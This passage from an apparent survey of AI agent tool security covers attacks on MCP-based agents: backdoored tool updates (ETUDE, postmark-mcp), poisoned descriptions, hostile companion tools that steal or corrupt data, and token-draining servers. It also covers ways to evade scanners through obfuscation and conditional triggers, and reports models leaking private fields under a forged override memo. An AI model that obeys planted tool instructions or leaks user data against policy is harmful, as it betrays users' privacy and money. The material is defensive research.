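| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

If a marketplace received 1,000 new repositories, ten of them malicious in the embedded style, all six scanners together (last row) would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 650 of the 990 honest ones (final column). Hu and colleagues report 81.4% accuracy for this combination, but malicious tools outnumber honest repositories six to one in their data, so a scanner that flagged everything would score 86%.

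False alarms also explain much of the scanners' apparent success with embedded tools. Bandit flags most benign code, so when it flags a benign tool with harmful code inside, the benign part may have triggered the flag. Hu and colleagues inspected 200 of the benign tools the scanners had flagged and found nothing malicious.

The scanners were best at detecting tools that send data out or download programs, and worst at detecting those that use up computing power. All six together missed 85% of standalone tools that occupy the graphics processor. Detection is hard partly because much of this behaviour is harmful only in context. A tool that computes heavily for several seconds may be editing a video. Hu and colleagues' test for credential theft required only that the tool find and read a `.env` file, and the legitimate part of postmark-mcp also loads one. Even a blind copy to a fixed address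 would be normal in a tool a company wrote to archive its own mail.

Zhao and colleagues had already reached a similar result in 2025 with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their 12 kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught four, all by their poisoned descriptions. Tencent's scanner caught all ten servers with harmful start-up code and seven of the ten with harmful code in a tool, but was weaker on misleading text. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. mcp-scan also has to start a server to examine it, so any harmful start-up code runs before the result appears. Snyk recommended mcp-scan after the postmark-mcp theft, though it conceded that this attack was a backdoor in code. A scanner that mainly reads descriptions would probably have passed postmark-mcp, whose description was honest.

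*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner without access to the code, in an offline mode that reads only the list of tools a server advertises. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server did harm and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than guessing. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the scanner could read the code. It still missed most malicious tools but almost never flagged a harmless one.

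Both groups recommend comparing a tool's description with what its code does. In Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, Weibo Zhao suggests checking the whole server this way, because checking each part separately misses the contradiction. The comparison suits postmark-mcp well because the tool's definition describes emailing a named recipient, but the code also emails somebody else. Neither group has measured how often such a comparison would raise false alarms.

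### Is this ordinary malware?

Koi calls postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world. Semgrep responds that in many ways it was not. Attackers had long been copying the names of trusted packages, publishing harmless versions and adding the harmful code later. The theft did not require an agent, since the extra line would also have copied newsletters sent by an ordinary program that used the same package.

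Hu and colleagues argue that malicious tools are fundamentally different from traditional malware, because traditional malware breaks into a system through a flaw, whereas an agent calls a malicious tool as part of its normal work. This contrast holds for malware that exploits flaws, but not for Trojan horses, which people have always installed and run willingly because they seemed useful. Several of the 13 behaviours, such as encrypting files or hijacking a processor, are also familiar from older malware. Familiar precautions therefore still apply. A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have lost nothing. Restricting the tool's process so that it could connect only to Postmark and read only its own folder would have limited most other thefts, but it would not have stopped this one, because the stolen copies left through Postmark as ordinary mail.

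The agent does change what the code receives. In a newsletter program, a programmer decides in advance which data goes to the mail function and can check that decision once. An agent makes that decision again at every step, and may combine material from a private file, a web page and last week's notes in one message. The publisher of a mail tool can therefore receive data that no programmer would have chosen to send it. Snyk adds that agents may send large volumes of mail that nobody reads first, so people have fewer chances to notice something odd.

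An agent may also hold credentials for several services and a memory that shapes its later actions, which an ordinary program often lacks. And it chooses tools by their descriptions, so an attacker can get strangers' agents to call a tool by describing it well, as ToolHijacker did. By contrast, a programmer has to choose an ordinary library and write the call to it.

Better models help against poisoned descriptions, but not when the attacker writes the tool's code. Even a model that followed its user's wishes perfectly would have sent Ann's summary through postmark-mcp, and if users had trusted the model with more of their correspondence, the publisher could have read more of it.

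## Hidden code compared with instructions to the model: the ETUDE experiment

Hostile code has succeeded more reliably than hostile instructions in separate studies, but those studies gave their attackers different goals and judged success differently. Kan and colleagues compared the two routes directly. Their attacker controls one tool's releases and pursues the same three goals through the tool's code in some runs and through its description in others. They focus mainly on a tool that is harmless when the user installs it and turns hostile in an update, as postmark-mcp did. They call their version of this attack ETUDE (Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution).

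### The two-by-two design

The experiment varies when the harm arrives and what carries it out.

| | The tool's code does the harm | The tool's description asks the model to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm present at installation | A new tool with malicious code, as in the tests by Hu and colleagues | A new tool with a poisoned description, as in MCPTox |
| Harm added by an update | ETUDE | A harmless description that the supplier rewrites after approval |

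Security researchers often call an attack in the bottom row a "rug pull". Shen and colleagues define the term broadly to include a trusted server replacing its descriptions, changing its code or redirecting its traffic to another address. They attribute the problem to the fact that MCP does not check that a tool's definition is still the one the user approved, and report that clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

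### Seven hosts, one text cleaner and three goals

The tool in the main experiment resembles the office assistant's `clean_text`. It standardises line endings and removes extra spaces and blank lines. In every task, the user asked the agent to clean one document once and return the complete text. The attacker's goals were all unrelated to that request.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Evidence of success |
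|---|---|---|
| Disclose a file | The contents of a separate file of fake credentials | The attacker's server received contents that match the file |
| Place an order | An order with a test service | The service's records contain the order, with the attacker's marker |
| Alter a note | A research note replaced with text the attacker chose | The file contains the complete replacement text |

An identifier linked each piece of evidence to the task that produced it. The user's own task counted as complete if the agent's final reply contained the whole cleaned document.

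The ETUDE experiment ran the tasks in seven hosts, which the paper calls frameworks: Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main comparison, all seven used the same lightweight model, GLM-5.3-Flash. In each of the four conditions, every combination of host and goal had five rounds of 20 tasks, for a total of 2,100 planned tasks per condition.

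The researchers also added a review gate, which the seven hosts do not normally include, to test whether an attacker gains anything by starting with a harmless version of a tool. Before a tool's first use, Cisco's scanner, with GLM-5.3-Flash as its language model, reviewed the code and could reject it. In the update conditions, the gate examined only the harmless version. Each host then loaded the hostile version in its usual way, for instance by restarting the tool's server, without another review.

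### The main comparison

| | Harm done by the tool's code | Harm requested of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Present at installation | 0% | 2.9% |
| Added by an update | 100.0% | 20.2% |

Kan and colleagues report a 100.0% success rate for updated code, although their results for individual hosts average 99.9%, or two failures in 2,100 tasks. The agent returned the complete cleaned text in 99.6% of tasks with updated code and 96.4% with updated instructions, so users would rarely have noticed either attack from the reply.

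The top row mostly reflects the gate, which withheld the hostile code in all 105 rounds and the poisoned description in 95. In the ten rounds where a poisoned description got through, the attack reached its goal in 60 of 200 tasks, close to the rate for updated descriptions. In a later test, disguised code that passed the same review at installation succeeded 96.7% of the time. Delivering an attack in an update therefore helps only if the gate reviews new tools but not later versions. Without a gate, hostile code would probably have done as well at installation as in an update.

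The bottom row is the fair comparison between routes, because both kinds of update avoided the review. Both attacks need the agent to call the text cleaner. With updated code, that call is enough. With an updated description, the model must also decide to make an extra call that has nothing to do with cleaning text, and it must fill in the arguments correctly. Kan and colleagues' counts show how much the attacker loses at each step:

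> (2,060 / 2,100) × (620 / 2,060) × (424 / 620) ≈ 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.68 ≈ 0.20

The updated tool did not run in 40 of the 2,100 tasks. In the remaining 2,060, the model made the extra call 620 times, and 424 of those calls achieved the attacker's goal. The other 196 all involved the research note, which the model overwrote with the output of the user's task instead of the attacker's text.

The loss at the last step depends on what counts as success. An attacker who only wanted to destroy the note would have succeeded in 42.4% of those tasks instead of 14.4%. This would raise the average success rate for instructions from 20.2% to about 29.5%. The hidden code altered the note exactly as specified in all 700 tasks.

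The 20.2% is also less precise than 2,100 tasks would suggest, because tasks in the same round often had the same result. In Codex CLI, for example, the instructions to disclose the file worked in every task of two rounds and in no task of the other three, so these five rounds provide little more information than five single attempts.

Two features of the set-up may have distorted the gap between the routes. Kan and colleagues report no tuning of their hostile descriptions, and GRAFT's results suggest that a tuned description could have done better, particularly if it changed the arguments of a call the user wanted instead of requiring an extra call. On the other hand, the researchers' software approved every call that a host asked it to confirm. A real user might have refused an unexpected call that placed an order, but would have had no reason to refuse the text cleaning they had just requested.

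### The same model in different hosts

Updated code succeeded in at least 99% of tasks for every host and goal. The results for updated instructions varied greatly, even though every host used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Host | File disclosed | Order placed | Note altered as specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 97% | 23% |
| Codex CLI | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 26% | 0% | 0% |
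| DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Goose | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pi | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues found the hostile instructions and the necessary tools in the saved tool definitions for both hosts. They suggest that each host's prompts and way of organising the work affect whether the model treats the added instructions as part of the tool's normal procedure. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Cursor's system prompt supports this.

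In Kan and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3-Flash was easy to manipulate in Claude Code but immune in OpenCode, so a claim that a model resists injection needs to name the host. The table is also poor evidence about Claude Code in general, because Claude Code was not running one of Anthropic's own models, which Shaikh and Montaruli found much harder to fool.

In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, by contrast, the choice of framework made little difference. The most likely reason the results differ is that they tested software libraries, which may add little text of their own to the context, while Kan and colleagues tested finished applications, whose developers have already decided how the agent should work.

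### Other models, other tools and the paper's headline figures

Kan and colleagues repeated the disclosure attack with three more model settings. Averaged over the seven hosts, the results were as follows.

| Model | Updated code | Updated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 99.9% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 98.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 93.6% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 93.4% | 0% |

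Depending on the combination of host and model, hidden code succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, and instructions to the model succeeded 0% to 100% of the time. In the four combinations where code succeeded 80% of the time, the agent also completed the user's task 80% of the time. The tool probably did not run properly in one of the five rounds, which would have stopped both the task and the attack.

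Instructions to the model succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash only a few times, and never when the model used reasoning. In MCPTox, by contrast, reasoning made Qwen3 models easier to fool. The DeepSeek result is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because all of the successes occurred in Claude Code, where reasoning reduced the success rate from 29% to zero.

The experiment included none of the strongest models of 2026. Judging by Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the best of them would rarely have obeyed the instructions.

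Hostile code can fail when a weak model calls the tool incorrectly. When Kan and colleagues replaced the text cleaner with a tool that computes statistics from a data table, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes passed it badly formatted data. In the note experiment, 33 such calls produced neither the statistics nor the attack, because the hostile operation ran only after the tool had read its input. Code still succeeded at least 60% of the time in each of the 36 combinations of four hosts, three tools and three goals. With the third tool, which creates calendar files, the attack always succeeded.

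The paper's abstract reports a success rate of 97.6% for hidden code, and its introduction reports a lead of 85.1% over instructions. These figures differ from the 100.0% and the 79.8-point gap in the main comparison because they cover other conditions. Kan and colleagues do not list those conditions, but an average over 42 combinations reproduces both figures: the 28 pairings of host and model for the disclosure goal, plus seven hosts for the order and seven for the note, all 14 with GLM-5.3-Flash. Over this set, code averages 97.6% and instructions 12.5%, a difference of 85.1 percentage points. The lead is larger because the additional models rarely obeyed the instructions. The figures of 100.0% and 20.2% are better for comparing the two routes because they use one model throughout and weight the three goals equally.

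### Approval that outlasts the code

All seven hosts let an updated tool keep the permissions the user had given the earlier version. Some prompted the user to confirm individual calls, but the prompt covered only the call and its arguments, not changes to the tool's code.

Cursor once had a similar weakness in how it started tools. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists each MCP server and the command that launches it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked for approval the first time a server appeared and then tied that approval to the server's name. Anyone who could edit the shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace it with a hostile one. Cursor would then run the new command each time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again and without a model deciding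 to run it.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fix on July 29. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. This protects the launch command but not the program it starts, which can still change if the command always fetches the newest version.

### Checking each update

A host could examine every new version before running it. Kan and colleagues tested three ways of doing so.

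The simplest compares files. A program computes a distance d between the approved file and the new one, which is small when the files are similar, and the host accepts the update only if

> d(approved version, new version) < t

for some threshold t. Kan and colleagues tried this on the three attacks and on 40 legitimate updates to the text cleaner, half of them small edits and half new features. A threshold of 145 blocked all three attacks, but it also blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate updates, including every new feature. A threshold of 233 let all the legitimate updates through and stopped only the attack on the note.

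The 22 updates were blocked partly because the text cleaner's file was only 808 bytes long, so any new feature changed much of it. The threshold of 145 would have blocked only one of 18 changes between successive versions of files from real servers published by AWS and GitHub. But an attack also changes a smaller share of a large file. When the researchers added hostile operations to one file in each of two real servers, the distances were only 9 and 3, within the range of routine maintenance. No threshold can solve this, because the distance measures how much of a file changed, not what the change does.

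Code review, in which Cisco's scanner and GLM-5.3-Flash checked each update, rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates whose code was readable. It rejected only 6.7% after the researchers obfuscated the code, making it hard to read without stopping it from running, and 85.0% of the obfuscated attacks succeeded. The 98.3% figure is probably optimistic, because it comes from three attacks on a tool so simple that reading a credential file looks out of place. Cisco's scanner missed most of the malicious tools that Hu and colleagues built around 13 behaviours.

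Honest developers also obfuscate code, usually to protect their intellectual property. Two other scanners reacted to whether code was readable and failed to separate legitimate updates from attacks. NVIDIA's SkillSpector rejected all three obfuscated attacks and all 20 obfuscated legitimate updates, and it accepted every readable package, hostile or not. SkillFortify did the reverse. A host could still refuse all unreadable code and review the rest. In these tests, that policy would have stopped nearly every attack, but it would also have blocked every honest tool with obfuscated code.

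A runtime audit runs the new version in an isolated environment and records what it does. In tests with the standard attacks, all 30 audits of hostile versions raised an alert, and none of the 30 audits of harmless versions did. Obfuscation made no difference. But an audit can detect only what the tool does during the test. Kan and colleagues also built a version that did harm only under certain conditions. The audit did not create those conditions and approved the tool in all ten trials. The same code then did harm in all ten ordinary runs.

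More tests would cover more conditions, though Kan and colleagues object to the expense. Their audits of long documents took 113 seconds on average, about six times as long as a code review. But each audit cost less than one cent in model fees, so a marketplace that serves thousands of users could afford even dozens per update. The more serious problem is that the auditor has to guess which conditions the attacker chose.

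### Tying approval to the exact code

Kan and colleagues propose tying approval to the code that somebody examined instead of to the tool's name. When the user approves a tool, the host would compute a cryptographic hash of its code and of the packages it depends on. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code does. Before running the tool again, the host would recompute the hash, and a mismatch would cancel the approval until someone reviewed the new version.

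*ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) had earlier proposed applying the same idea to tool definitions. Each supplier would sign its definitions with a private cryptographic key and give every changed definition a new version number. The client would check the signature and compare the definition with the one the user had approved. It would ask the user to approve the definition again if the version was new, or if the hash had changed but the version had not.

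ETDI would expose a supplier who quietly rewrote a tool's description, and would make it harder for a stranger to pose as a known supplier. It would probably miss the hostile update in ETUDE, which keeps the tool's name, description and list of arguments. The definition and its hash therefore stay the same, and the signature remains valid.

Bhatt and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and suggest that the definition also include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. But a tool can start copying files without changing either. In their own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool keeps its version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, which need not change the contract. They also propose a policy engine that would allow or deny each access to data, but a hostile server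 could bypass it unless something outside the server forced every access through it. They report no measurements of how well their proposals work against attacks.

Hashing the code itself would detect ETUDE, but only where the host can see the code. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the user can observe only its replies. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records how a trusted tool answers a set of test inputs, later sends it a secret selection of the same inputs, and compares the answers. In a trial with a simulated rug pull, this reduced the number of tasks that the altered tools affected from 15 of 16 to 9. ETUDE would pass the check because it returns the same cleaned text as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect theft that leaves the replies unchanged.

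They also tested 59 real tools repeatedly over eleven weeks and found that seven gave different responses even though their version numbers were fixed. A version number is evidently a poor substitute for a hash, although a different response does not prove an attack. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) recommends that clients store hashes of the packages they install, partly because the public MCP registry keeps no record of tool definitions to compare against.

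Frequent updates make any such approval scheme tiresome. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers across their releases and found that suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. Code changes that leave a tool's definition unchanged would add more prompts. A user who must approve each one will probably learn to click through them, as many already do with tool calls, so someone with the time and skill to read code would have to do the review. A host that stays on an approved version also goes without security fixes until someone approves the next one.

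A matching hash shows only that the running code is the same as the approved code. If the reviewer missed something hostile in that code, the hash will still match. Kan and colleagues therefore want the operating environment to restrict what each tool can do, whatever its code contains. That would be easy for the text cleaner, which needs neither the network nor any file on the disk. Denying it both would have prevented the disclosure, the order and the change to the note.

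## One hostile tool among honest ones

A text-cleaning tool with no network or disk access is still connected to the user's other tools through the agent. An attacker who supplies only one tool can try to make the agent send that tool data from the others, or pass false data from it to the others. The attacker can also waste the user's money.

In web browsers, the same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's data. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP defences, notes that MCP has no built-in equivalent. What one server returns stays in the agent's context, and as *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the agent may accidentally include it in a request to another server. *MCPHunt* (2026) studies this problem without an attacker. It plants fake secrets where agents will find them and tracks whether the agents copy them across a boundary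 during legitimate work. A hostile tool makes such copying more likely and gives an attacker a way to receive the data.

### Getting called alongside an honest tool

In *Les Dissonances*, a paper from a February 2026 security conference, Li, Cui and colleagues studied how a hostile tool can join a task that honest tools would otherwise do alone. Their attacker writes one tool's description, arguments and code. The tool sits in the same pool as honest ones, which is easy to arrange because developers often import tools in bundles. The hostile tool's description offers help with something an honest tool needs.

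For example, a tool that fetches financial news accepts only a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple. If the pool also contains a hostile tool described as converting company names into tickers, the agent calls that tool first. GPT-4o-mini did so even though it knew the tickers and could use the news tool without help. Other hostile tools are described as preparing data in a particular format, such as the list layout that a video search expects, or as helping in a particular situation, such as explaining error messages. If a hostile tool is described as checking results, the agent calls it after the honest tool.

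Unlike MCPTox's poisoned descriptions, which worked without a call to the poisoned tool, these descriptions make a believable offer, and the harm comes through the call. Li and colleagues express the first condition for success as

> Pr(T\* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T\* | S) + ε, with ε > 0

where S is the agent's current context, T\* is the set of tools it would most probably have picked, and t is the hostile tool. In words, the agent must be more likely to choose its usual tools plus the hostile one than its usual tools alone. The second condition is that the outcome stays close in meaning to what the honest tools would have produced. That is loose enough to allow a false number, since a stock price that is 10% too high still looks like a stock price.

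### Collecting and corrupting data

In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the two libraries that Li and colleagues studied, a tool may have no direct access to another tool's results, but the agent copies those results into the arguments of later calls. The attacker therefore adds an argument for the data they want to their own tool. One test tool was described as checking a location that the user had typed, and had a second argument for the user's current address. The agent filled in that argument whenever the address was in its context. A suggestive argument name was generally enough, even if the tool's description never mentioned the data.

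What the attacker can take or change depends on when the agent calls the hostile tool.

| Position | Data it can collect | Data it can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the honest tool | What the agent was about to send to the honest tool, and other details from the context | The honest tool's input |
| After the honest tool | The honest tool's results | The results that the agent uses or shows to the user |

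In one test, the hostile tool replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's. An honest tool that received Nike's ticker would return accurate data about the wrong company.

The office assistant could suffer both kinds of harm in one task. Suppose `clean_text` is described as a tool that prepares messages for `send_email`. It takes the text and the recipient's address, and supposedly uses the address to choose a suitable layout. The user again asks the assistant to email Ann a summary of the quarterly report.

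1. The model calls `read_file` and receives the report, which is already tidy.
2. The model writes the summary. Without the hostile tool, it would now call `send_email`.
3. It first calls `clean_text`, with the summary and Ann's address as arguments.
4. The code of `clean_text` sends both to its developer and returns the summary with one revenue figure changed.
5. The model passes the returned text to `send_email`, addressed to Ann, and tells the user that the job is done.

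The two honest tools did what their makers intended, and the email went to the right person, so checking the recipient would not reveal the attack. By Siu and colleagues' criteria, the call to `clean_text` arguably serves the user's objective, because preparing a message is part of sending it. Only data isolation could rule out the call, and only if the host barred the text cleaner from receiving email addresses. The false figure is easier to catch than the theft, because the summary the model wrote is still in the context for comparison.

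### What Chord measured

Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to find out how many real tools a hostile tool used alongside them could exploit. It works in three stages, each run by an agent based on GPT-4o.

In the first stage, Chord reads an honest tool's description, generates requests that need that tool, and writes two hostile companions, one to run before the honest tool and one after. It tries each companion on five requests, with a fresh agent each time. If the agent calls a companion in fewer than three, Chord rewords that companion's description and tries again. In the second stage, Chord gives the companion an argument for data related to the honest tool and checks whether the agent supplies it. In the third, it makes the companion return false data and checks whether the data spreads.

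Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from the two libraries' public repositories. They tested the 66 they could set up without paying for an account or building a complicated environment.

| Outcome in at least one of five rounds | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called the companion too | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| The companion collected data | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
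| The companion corrupted data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The paper rounds the first two totals down to 75% and 72%. Its introduction presents the last two percentages as shares of the tools whose companion was called, but the counts show they are shares of all 66. Among the 50 tools whose companion was called, the companion collected data from 96% and corrupted data for 90%.

One success in five rounds is a lenient criterion, since a trick that works 20% of the time would meet it in about 67% of tests (1 − 0.8⁵). Most companion tools were called much more reliably than that. Among the 50 exposed tools, the median success rate for running before the honest tool was 100% in both libraries. For running after it, the median was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Corruption was less reliable, with half of the affected tools showing it in two or more of the five rounds.

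Li and colleagues call the 50 tools vulnerable, although none of them needs to have a bug. The weakness is in how the agent chooses tools and passes data between them. Chord generated a new companion for each tool and tested it on requests that suited that tool, so the 76% is the share of tools for which somebody could build a working companion. A single hostile tool in an ordinary pool would affect far fewer tasks.

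The results also depend on the model. When Li and colleagues gave the LangChain companions to other models, the share of attempts in which the agent called the companion first fell from 75.2% with GPT-4o to 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. They conclude that models with stronger reasoning are usually more exposed, because they can infer how one tool might depend on another. Three models are weak evidence for that, particularly as Chord had used GPT-4o to develop the companions. Llama 4 Scout often sent invalid arguments or called both tools at once, so it partly escaped the attack by using tools poorly. None of the three is a leading model of 2026. Anthropic's newest models resisted poisoned descriptions well in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but those descriptions contained instructions that a model could recognise as hostile, whereas a companion tool may simply offer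 a service.

### Details an agent volunteers

Chord's companions requested data through arguments that the attacker had written. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether agents disclose private details to a weaker attacker, who writes no tools and cannot change existing ones. This attacker can only influence a document that the agent reads during its task, such as a launch checklist, and guess which fields the honest tool has.

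In each test, Dong and colleagues gave the model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to draft a neutral product offer as a tool call. The call had fields for all four details, although the task did not need them and the test's privacy policy prohibited sending them. The researchers combined six levels of pressure to fill in the fields with four versions of the privacy instructions, and tested five models once on each of the 24 combinations. At the highest level of pressure, a memo claimed that a compliance lead had overridden any instruction to leave the fields empty. The researchers counted a session as a leak if the call's arguments contained an exact copy of at least one detail.

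| Privacy instructions the model saw | Sessions with a leak, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 (66.7%) |
| Share as little as possible | 18 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four details without authorisation | 14 (46.7%) |
| The same ban, tied to this purpose and destination and placed above any memo | 8 (26.7%) |

In the 90 sessions where the model had seen a restriction, it broke the restriction 40 times. When a model leaked anything, it copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. The strictest instructions stopped both DeepSeek models from leaking in all 12 sessions, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18.

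Leak rates across all instructions ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is low partly because the test software could not extract any arguments from 10 of its 24 responses and counted these as sessions without a leak. Five of the 14 readable responses leaked, or 36%. The differences between models are also uncertain because the test used a single task and ran each combination only once.

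It is also unclear how much the attacker contributed to the leaks. The lowest level of pressure used only empty fields, with no memo, and Dong and colleagues do not report leaks by level. Some models may have filled in the fields just because they were there. If so, a memo is less dangerous than the totals suggest, but a hostile tool is more dangerous, because the tool's author decides which fields it has.

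The experiment captured the proposed calls locally and sent nothing. If the calls had been sent, the details would have reached the honest tool, and an attacker who had written only a memo would have needed some way to read them there. The developer of `clean_text` can read that tool's arguments directly, because they arrive at the developer's own code.

### Long chains of calls

A hostile tool can also do harm without taking or changing data. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gives the right answer but makes the agent use an enormous number of tokens to get it. The attacker controls the server's text and replies but not the user's request, the host or the model, and the attack starts only after the agent calls the tool for an ordinary reason.

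The altered server requires two extra arguments, a step number and a long list of numbers with no purpose. It reports progress and requests the next step if the list is complete, but requests another try if the model abbreviates the list. After the last step, the server returns the result that the honest version would have returned at once. Zhou and colleagues describe their changes as edits to text alone, but somebody who controls only a tool's description could not do this, because the server has to check each list and withhold the result.

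The attacker's aim, as they write it, is

> maximise over θ: E[C(τ)], subject to Pr(the task succeeds) ≥ p

where θ is the server's text, τ is the sequence of calls and replies, and C(τ) is the number of tokens the model writes along the way. Earlier attacks of this kind made a model ramble in a single reply, so the limit on the length of a reply, M, also limited the cost. With n calls the ceiling rises to nM. The experiments set M at 16,384 tokens and used about six calls, for a ceiling of roughly 98,000.

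Zhou and colleagues searched for effective wording by making small edits and keeping the versions that produced longer chains. They tested six models on simple tasks from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. These are the ToolBench results.

| Model | Tokens written, honest server | Tokens written, hostile server | Growth | Tasks completed, honest server | Attack worked and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
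| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline result is a 658-fold increase in tokens per query for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the average rose from 87 to 57,255. The number of tokens is a better guide to the damage than the ratio, which is high mainly because Mistral Large writes so little when the server is honest. Its total under attack was the smallest of any attacked model in the experiment.

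The figure also counts only the tokens the model writes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the Llama run in the table would cost about 82 cents instead of a quarter of a cent. A real bill would also include the text the model reads, which Zhou and colleagues' measure leaves out. If the model writes six equally long lists and each stays in the context, it reads one list before the second call, two before the third, and so on up to six before its final answer. That makes 21 lists in all, or about 286,000 input tokens for the Llama run. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and less again for text they have recently processed.

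A company that runs its own models loses capacity instead. The attack increased energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. It also filled 35% to 74% of the memory reserved for text in progress, compared with less than 1% normally. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half speed, so the attack also harms people who never used the hostile tool.

### Why a correct answer hides the attack

The hostile server's final reply is the same as the honest server's, so the agent's answer to the user is correct. Neither checking the answer by hand nor testing it against the expected result reveals the attack. The only signs are a delay, a larger bill and strange calls in a log that the user may never open.

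Checks on the content of those calls did little better. Zhou and colleagues gave full records of the runs to two models trained to spot unsafe behaviour, and separately asked the agent's model whether it should stop. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. A list of numbers is not dangerous content, and the model has no obvious reason to stop, because some real services require several steps before they release data. The extra calls also serve the user's objective in Siu and colleagues' sense, since the server will not return the result without them.

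Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator with placeholder data. Each task needed only one tool, so the agent had no honest alternative to switch to when that tool became tedious to use. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

### A test on later models

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea in a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent host that users extend with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The attacker publishes a skill instead of an MCP server. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each run incurred real charges.

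Consumption rose by a factor of 2 to 16, far less than in the simulator. The two sets of figures measure different things, because Dong and colleagues compared the tokens that the models read, and an OpenClaw agent reads many tokens even on an ordinary request. Their attack was also milder, with two to five steps and lists of at most 2,000 numbers. The agents' behaviour also explains part of the difference. Some wrote a short script to produce the list instead of writing it out token by token, which avoids most of the consumption that Zhou and colleagues measured. In other runs, consumption rose because the agent took many steps of trial and error, and some of these runs failed to finish the task.

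A sixteenfold increase is still a serious problem for anyone with a monthly quota. OpenClaw also puts the text of every enabled skill into the prompt on every call, so a verbose skill costs money even if the agent never uses it.

### What confines a single tool

Apart from what its code can reach on the user's machine, a hostile tool receives only what the agent passes to it. `clean_text` cannot collect an address that never entered the context, and it cannot corrupt a task that gives the agent no plausible reason to call it. A host can therefore limit the risk by giving each task only the tools it needs. If the user asks the agent to email Ann about lunch, the host can leave `clean_text` out of the pool.

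The tool also can't act until the agent calls it or reads its text, with two exceptions. A server on the user's machine can run code when it starts. MCP also has a feature called sampling, which lets a server request that the host run the model on its behalf. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* warns that a hostile server could use sampling to extract information from the context.

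Isolating tools while they run only partly solves the problem. IsolateGPT, a research system, runs each tool in its own compartment and asks the user's permission before passing one tool's data to another. Li and colleagues introduced a hostile tool described as adding tax and tips to a taxi fare. In all ten trials, IsolateGPT's planner placed it directly after the honest fare tool. The user could still refuse the transfer, but the request would look reasonable because a tool that adds tax to a fare needs the fare.

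Spending is easier to limit. Shen and colleagues, who call such attacks "denial of wallet", recommend tracking the cost of each session, watching for repetitive calls and setting strict time limits. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, honest tasks averaged at most about 1,300 tokens of output. A cap of 5,000 tokens would have cut the longest average run, about 90,000 tokens, by 94%.

Such a cap limits the loss but doesn't stop the attack. When Zhou and colleagues limited tokens or calls, the attack still worked against most models because it adapted to use up whatever the limit allowed. Agents that do long jobs also need much larger budgets than these one-tool tasks. A limit on how often the agent may call any one tool for a single request would suit this attack better, but it can leave the user with no answer instead of an expensive one if the agent reaches the limit before the server releases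 the result.

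## Control of the system prompt, and of the model itself

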